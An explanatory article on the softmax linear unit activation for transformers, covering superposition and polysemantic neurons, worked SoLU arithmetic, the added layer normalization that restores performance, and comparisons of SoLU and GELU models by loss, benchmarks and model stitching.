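# Softmax linear units and the features that layer normalization lets back in

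## Why the neurons of language models are hard to read

The softmax linear unit (SoLU) is an activation function for transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. An activation function is the simple nonlinear operation that a network applies between its matrix multiplications. Engineers usually choose one for speed or accuracy, but in *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic used SoLU to try to make the internal units of a trained model easier for people to understand. Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network into computations that a person can follow. Researchers in the field hope this will expose unsafe behaviour that tests of a model's outputs miss.

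By 2022 the Anthropic group had reverse-engineered small transformers without MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, also called feedforward layers) by rewriting the network's equations so that its intermediate values dropped out. The nonlinearity in an MLP layer prevents this, so anyone who wants to understand the layer has to find out what its intermediate values, called activations, encode. Elhage and colleagues compare a network's parameters to a compiled program and its activations to the program's variables, which a reader has to understand to make sense of the code.

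### The MLP block

A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it keeps a vector, and every layer adds something to that vector. The running sum is the residual stream. Attention modules carry information from one position to another, while MLP blocks work on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the standard block as

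Δh = W₂ · act(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the vector that the block reads from the residual stream. The first matrix, W₁, maps h to a much longer vector, the hidden layer, and the block adds a bias b₁. The activation function, written "act" here, then operates on the hidden layer. The second matrix, W₂, maps the result back to the original length, with a second bias b₂. Finally the transformer adds the output Δh to the residual stream, where later layers can read it.

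An MLP neuron is one coordinate of the hidden layer, read after the activation function. Some researchers call any coordinate of any vector in the network a neuron, but *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses the word only in this narrower sense, for reasons given in the next subsection. Each neuron has one row of W₁, which determines the inputs that activate it, and one column of W₂, which determines what it adds to the residual stream.

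The original transformer used ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The baseline models for SoLU used GELU, a smoother relative:

GELU(x) ≈ x · sigmoid(1.7x), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

An input of 1 gives about 0.85, and an input of −1 gives about −0.15. Large positive inputs pass almost unchanged, and large negative ones come out close to zero. The formulas here describe the classic block design that SoLU modifies, but many newer models, including Llama 3, use a gated variant.

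GELU computes each neuron's value from that neuron's input alone. Two other standard operations act on a whole vector at once, and the SoLU models bring both into the MLP block. Softmax, which transformers otherwise use for attention weights and for next-token probabilities, turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The softmax of (2, 1, 0) is about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). The outputs always sum to 1, so raising one input lowers every other output.

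Layer normalization (LN) puts a vector on a standard scale:

LN(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / √(s² + ε) + βᵢ

Here μ is the mean of the vector's entries, s² is their variance, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learns. The small constant ε, typically 0.00001, keeps the denominator away from zero when all the entries are nearly equal. With γ at 1 and β at 0, the vector (6, 2, 6, 2) has mean 4 and standard deviation 2, so LN returns (1, −1, 1, −1), ignoring the negligible effect of ε.

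### Why features might line up with neurons

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is base64" (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). The number of possible states of a layer grows exponentially with its width, so nobody can study them one at a time. Decomposing the layer into features that can be understood separately gives researchers a list to study instead. The usual working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the activation vector is a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues support this assumption with evidence and theoretical argument in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a follow-up from September 2022, but grant that it is not trivial.

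The remaining problem is to find the directions. The individual coordinates of the residual stream do not help. If we multiplied every vector in the stream by an invertible matrix M and folded the inverse of M into the weights that read the stream, the coordinates would change but, layer normalization aside, the model's outputs would not. There is therefore no special reason to expect an individual coordinate to have a meaning, and researchers say that such a space has no privileged basis.

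The hidden layer of an MLP block is different because its activation function acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU maps the vector (1, −1) to (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so rotating the hidden layer can change what the network computes. The coordinates on which the activation function acts therefore form a privileged basis. This is why it makes sense to ask what a single MLP neuron means, and why *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reserves the word "neuron" for these units.

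A privileged basis also makes it plausible that features line up with neurons. If a feature has its own neuron, the nonlinearity can cut off weak values of that feature without affecting any other. A feature spread over many neurons passes through the nonlinearity in pieces, each mixed with whatever else those neurons carry. Alignment isn't guaranteed, but it does happen. In image models, researchers have found neurons for curves, for dog heads at a particular orientation and for famous people. The curve detectors have been studied most closely. *Softmax Linear Units* recounts that Cammarata and colleagues devoted two papers and seven lines of evidence to a handful of them. A neuron that responds to one feature is called monosemantic.

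### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws, which are each easy to recognise but have nothing obvious in common. They concede that cat paws and car fronts might share some deep property that people fail to see, and some neurons that looked meaningless did become clear once somebody proposed the right hypothesis. But they think it simpler to suppose that the network has put unrelated features together.

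They found the problem especially severe in transformer language models. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 could write short explanations capturing more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 (under 2%) of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an earlier language model. The count is only an indirect measure of polysemanticity, because it also depends on how well GPT-4 explains neurons.

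Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if it activates strongly for two distinct concepts and if changing those activations also changes the model's behaviour on both. This is a stricter test than looking only at what activates the neuron.

One proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. If a layer with 1,000 neurons represents 5,000 features, some neurons must help represent several features. But polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents just two features, one along the direction (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). Both neurons are polysemantic, yet the layer has no more features than dimensions, and a rotation would align each feature with its own neuron.

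The essay on polysemanticity lists several ways neurons could become polysemantic without superposition. Training may stop at a good but suboptimal solution that mixes features by accident. A network may use one neuron for two features that usually occur together. The computation itself may also require mixtures. For example, a small network can naturally multiply x by y using x + y and x − y, so a researcher who expects separate neurons for x and y will find that each neuron responds to both. A network might also represent some information in a form that does not correspond to directions at all. The essay still concludes that superposition probably causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity in real models, but it does not demonstrate the alternatives in them either.

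Polysemanticity and superposition also require different evidence. One well-studied neuron is enough to establish polysemanticity. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* points out that showing superposition conclusively requires identifying more features than the layer has neurons. In 2022 nobody had done that for a language model, and superposition was the favoured explanation largely because it seemed more natural than the alternatives.

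### Three features in two dimensions

How can a space hold more features than dimensions without hopeless confusion? The smallest interesting case has three features and two dimensions. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with the colours red, green and blue, which they place at 120 degrees to one another:

red = (1, 0), green = (−1/2, √3/2), blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

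Reading a feature back means taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction, then applying ReLU. If red alone is present at strength 1, the stored vector is (1, 0), and the three dot products are 1 for red, −1/2 for green and −1/2 for blue. The two values of −1/2 are interference, which occurs because the green and blue directions are not perpendicular to red's. ReLU sets both to zero, so the readout is exactly right.

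With red and green both present at strength 1, the stored vector is (1/2, √3/2). The dot products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, which ReLU turns into 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so the readout recovers the right two features at half their strength. With all three present, the vectors cancel to (0, 0), the same vector that is stored when no feature is present. Different partial mixtures can also share a vector. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that a dark red, with strengths (1/3, 0, 0), and a salmon pink, with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3), are both stored as (1/3, 0). If no more than two features can be present at once, every stored vector has a single interpretation.

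This scheme depends on features being sparse, meaning rarely present. Most features of text seem to be sparse, since few tokens refer to any particular person or belong to a sentence about music. Suppose each of the three features is present 1% of the time, independently of the others. Two or more then coincide in about 3 cases out of 10,000, and when any feature is present, 99% of the time it is the only one and the readout is perfect. If each feature were present half the time, two or more would coincide in half of all cases, and the scheme would be useless.

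Wider layers improve this trade-off considerably. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. The Welch–Rankin bound gives the smallest possible value for the largest overlap between any two directions. For three features in two dimensions it is 1/2, as in the example. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions it is about 0.03, although the bound may not be reachable for every combination of sizes.

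Small networks do find such arrangements in training. *Toy Models of Superposition* trained networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them, using the same readout as above with a learned bias added. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% absence, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A linear network never gained by storing more features than it had dimensions, because without ReLU it could not filter out the interference.

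In these networks the compressed layer had no activation function and so no privileged basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* therefore also studies versions with ReLU in the hidden layer, which is closer to an MLP block. It reports that features lined up with neurons there when the features were common. As the features became sparser, more neurons became polysemantic, and some networks contained both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. Many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with smaller weights. Anyone who looked only at such a neuron's strongest activations would see the main feature and take the neuron for monosemantic. The true features were known because the data was constructed, which is not the case for a real language model, and the paper describes it as very unclear how much of this carries over.

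### Two responses

A researcher who accepted the superposition hypothesis in 2022 had two options. The first was to train a model with less superposition, so that more of its neurons could be read directly. The second was to disentangle an ordinary model's features after training, by searching for a set of directions that outnumber the neurons, with only a few active at a time. Mathematicians call this second task sparse coding or dictionary learning.

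Disentangling after training does not alter the model, so it does not affect performance. This approach led to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn such a set of directions. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were using them to extract features from models with billions of parameters. Training against superposition should hurt performance at a given model size if overlapping storage lets a layer do what would otherwise require a much wider one. In the toy networks, a penalty on hidden activations easily removed superposition but increased the error.

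Elhage and colleagues nevertheless took the first option with SoLU. They suspected that superposition would be easier to avoid during training than to undo later, and they hoped to find an architectural change that reduced it without making the model worse.

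## How the softmax linear unit makes neurons compete

Elhage and colleagues began with a list of five architectural properties that might reduce polysemanticity. The Chinese-language study notes *Softmax Linear Units (SoLU)* summarise the argument for each. SoLU provides three of these properties, at least approximately: activation sparsity, lateral inhibition and superlinearity.

### Properties that might reduce polysemanticity

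Activation sparsity means that only a few neurons in a layer are active at once. It may discourage superposition because polysemantic neurons are ambiguous. If a neuron responds to both cat heads and car fronts, later layers can distinguish the two only through the activity of other neurons. Superposition may therefore need more active neurons than there are features present, and an architecture that keeps most neurons inactive limits this extra activity.

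Lateral inhibition, a term from neuroscience, is one way to get sparsity. *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks* (Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras, 2024) uses the term for a mechanism in which a winning neuron amplifies its own activation and inhibits the others. The competition has to produce a few clear winners, because if all the neurons suppress one another equally, they all end up with small activations and the layer is no sparser than before.

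A superlinear activation function grows faster than its input, as x² does for positive x. Suppose a feature has strength x and sits in one neuron, which squares it to output x². If the network instead spreads the feature evenly over N neurons while keeping the vector the same length, each neuron gets x/√N and outputs x²/N, so the output vector has length x²/√N. Spreading a feature over four neurons therefore halves the length of the output, and the network needs larger activations or output weights to compensate. ReLU has no such effect because it leaves a vector of positive numbers unchanged.

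Squaring also makes two features interfere more when they share a neuron. If they contribute a and b to its input, the neuron outputs (a + b)², which exceeds a² + b² by 2ab. This extra term is the interference, and it appears only when both features are present.

SoLU doesn't use the other two properties. Weight sparsity means that most connections between neurons are zero. If features in neighbouring layers each have their own neuron, a single weight can set how strongly one activates the other, whereas features spread across many neurons need many small weights to do the same. But this argument requires a privileged basis on both sides of the weight matrix, and a transformer's MLP block reads from and writes to the residual stream, which doesn't have one.

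The last idea is to get more neurons for the same computation or number of parameters. If superposition comes from a shortage of neurons, more of them should help. Enlarging the model may not, because a more capable model may also have more features to represent. Some architectures might add neurons with less computation or fewer parameters, but SoLU keeps the number of neurons the same and changes only how they interact.

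### From sigmoid to softmax

The softmax linear unit's design started from GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) defined in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* as xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. GELU is approximately x · sigmoid(1.7x). Both expressions multiply the input by a gate, a number between 0 and 1.

The sigmoid is a softmax with only two entries, one of which is always zero:

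sigmoid(z) = exp(z) / (exp(z) + exp(0))

A GELU neuron's gate therefore depends on how its own input compares with a fixed value of 0. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a softmax over all the neurons in the layer, so that each neuron's gate depends on how its input compares with everyone else's:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · softmax(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Here x is the vector of pre-activations, W₁h + b₁ in the notation of the MLP block. Omitting the factor of 1.7 doesn't limit what the network can compute. For any positive constant c, x · softmax(cx) equals SoLU(cx)/c, so the weights before and after the activation function can absorb the constant.

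The word "linear" in the name fits a neuron that has nearly all of the softmax weight. Its gate is close to 1, so its output is close to its input. The function is far from linear for every other neuron.

Because the softmax shares add up to 1, the outputs of a SoLU layer sum to a weighted average of its inputs, which can never exceed the largest input. If 100 neurons in a GELU layer each receive an input of 4, their outputs total about 400. In a SoLU layer, the same neurons' outputs would total at most 4, or 0.04 each. *Neuron to Graph* (2023), which presents an automatic method for interpreting neurons in a SoLU model, describes the function as penalising many neurons for firing at once.

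### What happens to small vectors

Elhage and colleagues illustrate SoLU with the first three vectors below, rounding most of the results to whole numbers. More exact values, with GELU for comparison and one extra vector, are:

| Input | GELU (approximation) | SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (4.00, 0.85, 4.00, 0.85) | (1.905, 0.024, 1.905, 0.024) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4.00, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
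| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (1.94, 1.94, 1.94, 1.94) | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50) |

In the first row, the large inputs are 4 times the small ones. After SoLU they are about 80 times as large, because SoLU multiplies the ratio by exp(4 − 1), which is about 20. The small values almost vanish, which is the approximate sparsity the designers wanted. The two large neurons also suppress each other. The softmax gives each a weight of a little under half, so each loses a little over half of its value.

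The second and third rows compare a feature concentrated in one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), with a feature spread over four, (1, 1, 1, 1). SoLU passes the concentrated one almost intact and cuts the spread one to a quarter of its size. The comparison is slightly unfair because the first vector has length 4 and the second has length 2. The vector (2, 2, 2, 2) also has length 4, and SoLU shrinks it to length 1, compared with 3.79 for the concentrated vector. GELU gives these two vectors nearly equal lengths, about 3.87 for (2, 2, 2, 2) and 4.00 for (4, 0, 0, 0).

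The network can't undo the suppression with larger output weights, because the fraction of a spread feature that is lost depends on what else is active. For example, in a layer of five neurons, a feature might be spread over the first four, each with an input of 1. If the fifth neuron has an input of 0, SoLU gives the first four about 0.23 each. If the fifth has an input of 6, they get about 0.0066 each, which is 35 times less, and no fixed output weight can correct for both cases. A feature with its own neuron can also lose strength when another neuron has a large input, but it needs less total input to keep a large share of the softmax.

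These examples show that SoLU discourages spreading a feature over many neurons. As the study notes point out, they do not prove that it discourages overlap between features. Two unrelated features could both use the first neuron, producing (4, 0, 0, 0) whenever either is present. SoLU would pass both at nearly full strength, and the neuron would be polysemantic.

The sparsity argument answers this in part. Later layers cannot distinguish the two features if they produce identical vectors, so the network has to activate another neuron as well. If it represents one feature as (4, 4, 0, 0) and the other as (4, 0, 4, 0), SoLU gives each active neuron slightly less than 2. If the second signal is weaker, as in (4, 1, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 1, 0), the shared neuron keeps about 3.68, and the neuron that distinguishes the features outputs about 0.05. A later layer can still read that small output, so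 SoLU makes overlap harder but does not rule it out.

A hard top-k rule would be stricter than SoLU because it keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Later layers would then receive no information about the other neurons except that they were not in the top k. SoLU never sets a nonzero input exactly to zero, and the small values it leaves still carry information.

### The effect of width

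The examples have four neurons, but real layers have thousands, and every one of them adds to the denominator of the softmax. Even a neuron with an input of 0 adds exp(0) = 1. The table gives the output of a single neuron when all the others in its layer have an input of 0:

| Input to the neuron | SoLU, 4 neurons | SoLU, 2,048 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 3.79 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 7.99 | 4.74 |
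| 12 | 12.00 | 11.85 |

With 2,048 neurons, an input of 4 is no longer enough to dominate. The neuron's share of the softmax is exp(4) / (exp(4) + 2,047), or about 2.6%. Its share reaches half when exp(x) = 2,047, at x ≈ 7.6. For the model examined in *Neuron to Graph*, which has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, the same calculation gives about 8.0. The threshold rises with the logarithm of the width, so a layer ten times as wide needs an input only about 2.3 higher.

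The right-hand column also shows where SoLU is superlinear. Doubling the input from 2 to 4 multiplies the output by about 14, and doubling it again to 8 multiplies the output by about 46. Once the neuron has nearly the whole softmax, its output grows in proportion to its input. SoLU is therefore superlinear while the neuron's share of the softmax is still growing, and this range is long in a wide layer.

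*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves a general form of this effect while studying attention. If the inputs to a softmax stay between fixed bounds, every share shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of inputs n grows, so no entry can stay dominant. A SoLU layer can avoid this because its inputs are not bounded, and the network can learn weights that make them larger. The network can also lower the inputs of inactive neurons. If the other 2,047 neurons have inputs of −2 instead of 0, the input a neuron needs to take half of the softmax falls from 7.6 to 5.6.

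In a trained network, some neurons may therefore clearly dominate the softmax even in a very wide layer. When none do, SoLU has the problem described in the notes under lateral inhibition. With 2,048 roughly equal inputs, each neuron gets about 0.05% of the softmax, and the whole output vector is tiny. The small output matters for the layer normalization that Elhage and colleagues later placed after SoLU. They added it after finding that SoLU alone made their models perform worse.

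### What the derivatives imply for training

Training adjusts a network's weights by following derivatives, so the derivatives of SoLU show how the competition affects learning. Write s for softmax(x) and y for the output of SoLU. A neuron's output changes with its own input at the rate

∂yᵢ/∂xᵢ = sᵢ(1 + xᵢ(1 − sᵢ))

and with the input of a different neuron j at the rate

∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ = −xᵢ sᵢ sⱼ

When a neuron has almost the whole softmax, sᵢ and the first derivative are both close to 1, so the neuron learns much as a linear unit would. The derivative can be considerably larger when the neuron has an intermediate share. For the neuron in the 2,048-wide layer that has half the softmax with an input of 7.6, it is about 2.4, because raising the neuron's input also raises its share.

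If a neuron's share sⱼ is nearly zero on a given token, training on that token barely changes the neuron's incoming weights, because raising xⱼ affects the layer's outputs only through terms that contain sⱼ. In a layer of 2,048 neurons that all receive 0, the derivative of each neuron's output with respect to its own input is about 0.0005, compared with 0.5 for GELU at the same input.

The cross term is negative for positive xᵢ, so raising one neuron's input inhibits the other neuron by lowering its output. The product sᵢsⱼ is large only when both neurons have substantial shares, so strong neurons mainly inhibit other strong neurons. In the (4, 1, 4, 1) example, raising the first input from 4 to 4.1 adds about 0.15 to the first neuron's output and subtracts about 0.09 from the third's.

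Raising a weak neuron's input can lower the layer's total output. If we raise the second input in the same example slightly, the second neuron's output grows by about 0.047 per unit of input, but the two strong neurons' outputs fall by about 0.090 combined. On such tokens, training will tend to push the weak neuron's input down if later layers depend on the strong neurons and have little use for the weak one, and up if they need the weak neuron's signal. Neurons that are active together reduce each other's outputs, but this alone doesn't determine which features the network will give their own neurons.

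Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras report a related result for image classifiers. Their layer computes x · (1 + softmax(x)), which is the input plus SoLU of the input. They state a lemma that this amplifies the winning neuron's gradients and makes its weight updates larger than those of its rivals. They also conjecture that the amplification behaves well only with stronger weight regularisation (a penalty on large weights), inputs limited to the range from −6 to 6, or both. Their layer is much gentler than SoLU because it adds the original input back, so the losing neurons keep their values and continue to learn, and only the winner gets a substantial boost.

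SoLU shrinks an isolated negative value almost to zero, turning (−4, 0, 0, 0) into about (−0.02, 0, 0, 0). The negative neuron also barely affects the other neurons, since exp(−4) adds only 0.018 to the softmax denominator. A feature that drives its neuron strongly negative therefore cannot win the competition, and the network has to represent it with a positive value for it to pass through at full strength.

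The derivative of a neuron's output with respect to its own input changes sign at xᵢ = −1/(1 − sᵢ), which is close to −1 in a wide layer. Below that point, a more negative input brings the output back towards zero, because the share sᵢ shrinks faster than the input grows in magnitude. GELU has a similar dip at an input of about −0.75. The cross term also changes sign when xᵢ is negative, so raising another neuron's input raises the negative output towards zero. Competition therefore reduces the size of an output whether it is positive or negative.

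GELU and SoLU differ sharply when all the inputs are negative. GELU compares each input with zero, so it turns (−4, −4, −4, −4) into four values of about −0.0001. SoLU compares the inputs only with one another, so each neuron gets a softmax weight of 1/4 and outputs −1. In a wide layer where every input is −4, each output would be much closer to zero, but the outputs would still sum to −4. SoLU has no fixed level below which it shuts a neuron off, because whether an input counts as weak depends entirely on the rest of the layer.

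### Competition within blocks

In the larger models, each neuron competed with only part of its layer. Elhage and colleagues trained these models with tensor parallelism, which splits a layer's computation across several accelerators (the specialised chips used for training), so no single accelerator held all the activations of an MLP layer. A softmax over the whole layer would have required extra communication between accelerators for every token, so the researchers applied the softmax separately to the block of neurons on each accelerator. They split the added layer normalization in the same way.

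Neurons in different blocks therefore do not inhibit each other directly, and each block can have its own dominant neuron. Blocking also weakens the effect of width. If we divide 2,048 neurons into eight blocks of 256, for example, a neuron with input 4 outputs about 0.71 instead of 0.10 when all the others are at 0, and an input of only 5.5 gives it half of its block's softmax. Despite this considerable change to the competition, Elhage and colleagues saw no substantial effect on performance or interpretability, although they describe these experiments as informal.

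## The added layer normalization: performance restored, scale erased

In their first experiments, Elhage and colleagues replaced GELU with SoLU and changed nothing else. The neurons looked much more interpretable, but the models generally predicted text only as well as GELU models 30–50% smaller, and performance dropped more in larger models.

The superposition hypothesis predicts some loss of performance, but this loss was too large for practical use. Elhage and colleagues point out that anyone can get an interpretable model by giving up enough performance, for example by replacing the network with a linear regression. They also estimate that companies would have to spend millions of dollars more to train a weakened model to match an ordinary one, and they doubt any company would agree to this.

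They solved the problem with an extra layer normalization (LN) directly after the activation function, so that the MLP block becomes

Δh = W₂ · LN(SoLU(W₁h + b₁)) + b₂

This post-activation LN restored the lost performance and kept the gain in interpretability. Elhage and colleagues had added it on the intuition that it might correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. They now believe it also helps in a less welcome way, by what they describe as smuggling superposition through the activation function. A feature spread over many neurons comes out of SoLU as a set of very small values, and the LN can enlarge them again before they reach the rest of the network.

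Each neuron now has a pre-LN activation and a post-LN activation. The matrix W₂ multiplies the post-LN values, so only these affect the rest of the model, but Elhage and colleagues interpret the pre-LN values. Anyone who studies a SoLU model has to distinguish the two. The interpretability library TransformerLens calls the pre-LN values "mid", a name it uses only for SoLU models with this LN, according to the code comments in *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*.

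### Measuring performance in units of model size

To check that the repair worked, Elhage and colleagues trained ordinary GELU models and SoLU models with the added LN at sizes from one layer and about 10 million parameters to 64 layers and about 50 billion. Each size had roughly four times as many parameters as the one before. The two models at each size were otherwise identical in architecture and training settings.

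They compared the models mainly by loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A loss lower by 0.01 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1% more probability. Loss falls slowly even when a model grows a great deal, so it is hard to tell from the size of a difference whether it matters.

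The researchers therefore converted each loss difference into a multiplier on model size. They used a scaling law, a curve that predicts an ordinary model's loss from its size, to find the size an ordinary model would need to match the SoLU model's loss. They then divided that size by the SoLU model's actual size to get the multiplier. In their example, an ordinary model has a loss of 2.3 with 1 billion parameters and 2.1 with 2 billion, so a SoLU model that reaches 2.1 with 1 billion parameters would have a multiplier of 2. The 30–50% penalty for SoLU alone corresponds to a multiplier between 0.5 and 0.7.

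With the added LN, the multiplier stayed between 0.95 and 1.05 at every size, and was 1.01 for the largest model. In most cases the loss differed by no more than about 0.01 nats, out of total losses of 1.6 to 3 nats. If equal percentage changes in size have roughly equal effects on loss, the original penalty was about 0.07 to 0.14 nats, or 7 to 14 times as large. Elhage and colleagues saw a possible trend in SoLU's favour as the models grew, but thought it was more likely to be noise. Either way, the penalty no longer increased with model size.

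Similar average losses can hide a weakness at a particular task, so the researchers also ran seven downstream tests:

- LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage
- HellaSwag, in which it chooses a plausible continuation of a text
- ARC and OpenBookQA, which consist of science questions
- MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects
- TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge
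- arithmetic problems

The SoLU and ordinary models performed similarly on most of the seven tests. The SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and the ordinary models seemed better at TriviaQA, but there was no systematic trend either way. We might expect the TriviaQA result if SoLU left less room for rarely used facts, but nobody tested that explanation. With seven tests at several model sizes, a few differences could also arise by chance.

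With code suited to the accelerators, SoLU also slowed training by less than 1%, because the softmax takes very little computation compared with the block's two matrix multiplications.

These results come from one family of transformers. The models resemble GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but they have a longer context of 8,192 tokens, encode token positions differently, and were trained on data with a larger share of books. Elhage and colleagues do not claim that their findings necessarily apply to other designs.

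### How much of the recovery belongs to SoLU

The SoLU models differ from the baselines in both their activation function and their extra LN. This matters because there is evidence that an LN in that position also helps ordinary models. *NormFormer* (Shleifer, Weston and Ott, 2021) puts an LN directly after GELU in the MLP block, together with other small additions to the transformer, to correct a mismatch in training in which the early layers received much larger gradients than the later ones.

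When they removed only this LN from a 125-million-parameter model and kept the other additions, its perplexity rose from 15.88 to 16.14. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the LN had lowered the loss by ln(16.14/15.88), or about 0.016 nats. That is slightly more than the typical difference between the SoLU models and their baselines. If an LN would improve those baselines by a similar amount, SoLU still hurts performance, and the LN's ordinary benefit hides it. In the SoLU experiments, 5% of model size corresponds to about 0.01 nats, so the hidden effect would be equivalent to roughly 8% of model size.

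A direct test of whether SoLU itself hurts performance would compare SoLU plus LN with GELU plus LN. Elhage and colleagues trained a 16-layer model with the LN and without SoLU, but they used it to study how readable its neurons were and did not include it in their loss comparison. The existing comparison is enough for a developer who wants to know whether a SoLU model can compete with a standard one, but it is weaker evidence that SoLU itself does not hurt performance.

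The *NormFormer* result also suggests that the LN does something special for SoLU, because the ordinary benefit of an extra LN seems much too small to explain the recovery. A gain of 0.016 nats is far smaller than the 0.07 to 0.14 nats that the LN apparently recovered. All the *NormFormer* additions together improved a 1.3-billion-parameter model by only about 0.022 nats. These figures come from different models and data, so the comparison is rough.

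The comparison is also uncertain because Elhage and colleagues did not search for the best training settings for either kind of model. They argue that this probably put SoLU at a disadvantage, because the shared settings came from earlier work on the baseline. This is plausible, but tuning might also improve the baseline. When Shleifer and colleagues raised the learning rate of an ordinary 125-million-parameter model from 0.001 to 0.003, its loss fell by about 0.026 nats, more than twice the typical gap between SoLU and GELU. The SoLU results show that the two designs perform about equally well under one reasonable set of conditions, but they cannot establish whether either is a few per cent better.

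### Equal loss with different representations

Two models can make equally good predictions and still represent text differently. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) looked for such a difference between GELU and SoLU models by stitching them together. Stitching runs a text through the early layers of one model, converts the output with a small trained map, and passes it to the later layers of another model. If the stitched model predicts text well, the first model's representation contains what the second model's later layers need, in a form the map can convert.

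The researchers used small models trained by Neel Nanda, who coauthored the SoLU paper. One GELU and one SoLU model had three layers and 9.4 million parameters each, and another pair had four layers and 13 million each. They cut the models between layers. The map multiplied the residual stream vector by a matrix and added a constant, and it included an extra layer normalization. During stitching, they trained only the map and kept both models fixed.

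At every layer that Brown and colleagues examined, loss increased more when they fed a SoLU model's representation into a GELU model than when they did the reverse. They suggest that GELU representations may contain strictly more useful information for predicting text, and they conjecture that SoLU reduces a layer's effective capacity. They compare this to earlier stitching results for image models of different widths.

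They also stitched each model to itself. In principle the map then only has to leave the vector unchanged, so any remaining penalty shows how hard the map is to train. From the smallest penalty to the largest, the order was:

1. SoLU into SoLU
2. GELU into GELU
3. GELU into SoLU
4. SoLU into GELU

Both mixed combinations did worse than either model stitched to itself. This is good evidence that the two kinds of model represent text differently, and that a simple map does not fully convert one representation into the other.

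The order is weaker evidence that SoLU representations contain less information. SoLU into SoLU may have the smallest penalty because the later layers of a SoLU model tolerate an imperfect map better. That tolerance would help when stitching GELU into SoLU but not SoLU into GELU, so the asymmetry could appear even if the early layers of both models contained equally useful information. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to measure what the early layers contain without relying on either model's later layers.

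Brown and colleagues also caution that their models are small and that larger ones may behave differently. Still, their experiment shows why a multiplier near 1 does not prove that SoLU leaves a model's internal workings unchanged. Loss measures only the final predictions, and a network can reach the same loss while storing its features in another form or representing different features.

### Why the softmax denominator cancels

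The added LN changes SoLU more than its modest role suggests. If we multiply every entry of a vector v by a positive number α, its mean μ becomes αμ and its standard deviation s becomes αs. Leaving out the small constant ε and the learned scale and shift for now, LN then gives

(αvᵢ − αμ) / (αs) = (vᵢ − μ) / s

so LN(αv) = LN(v). The output depends on the relative sizes of the entries and not on their overall scale. The proof needs s to be greater than zero, which rules out a vector whose entries are all equal.

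SoLU divides x · exp(x) by the sum Z = Σⱼ exp(xⱼ). This denominator is positive and has the same value for every neuron at a given token position, so dividing by it only rescales the vector. LN removes the rescaling:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x) / Z) = LN(x · exp(x))

For the input (4, 0, 0, 0), SoLU gives about (3.79, 0, 0, 0), while x · exp(x) gives about (218.4, 0, 0, 0). Layer normalization turns both into (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58).

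Elhage and colleagues point out that a network with the activation x · exp(x) followed by LN would therefore train identically, with only the intermediate values differing. They mention that one could train with the exponential version and switch to SoLU afterwards, which would avoid the small amount of computation the softmax adds. However, exponentials grow so quickly that they can overflow. In a common 16-bit number format, whose largest value is 65,504, x · exp(x) overflows once x exceeds about 8.9.

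This result is surprising because the softmax was supposed to make neurons compete. The function x · exp(x) acts on each neuron separately, as GELU does. Once the denominator has cancelled, any competition that reaches the rest of the network must come from the layer normalization.

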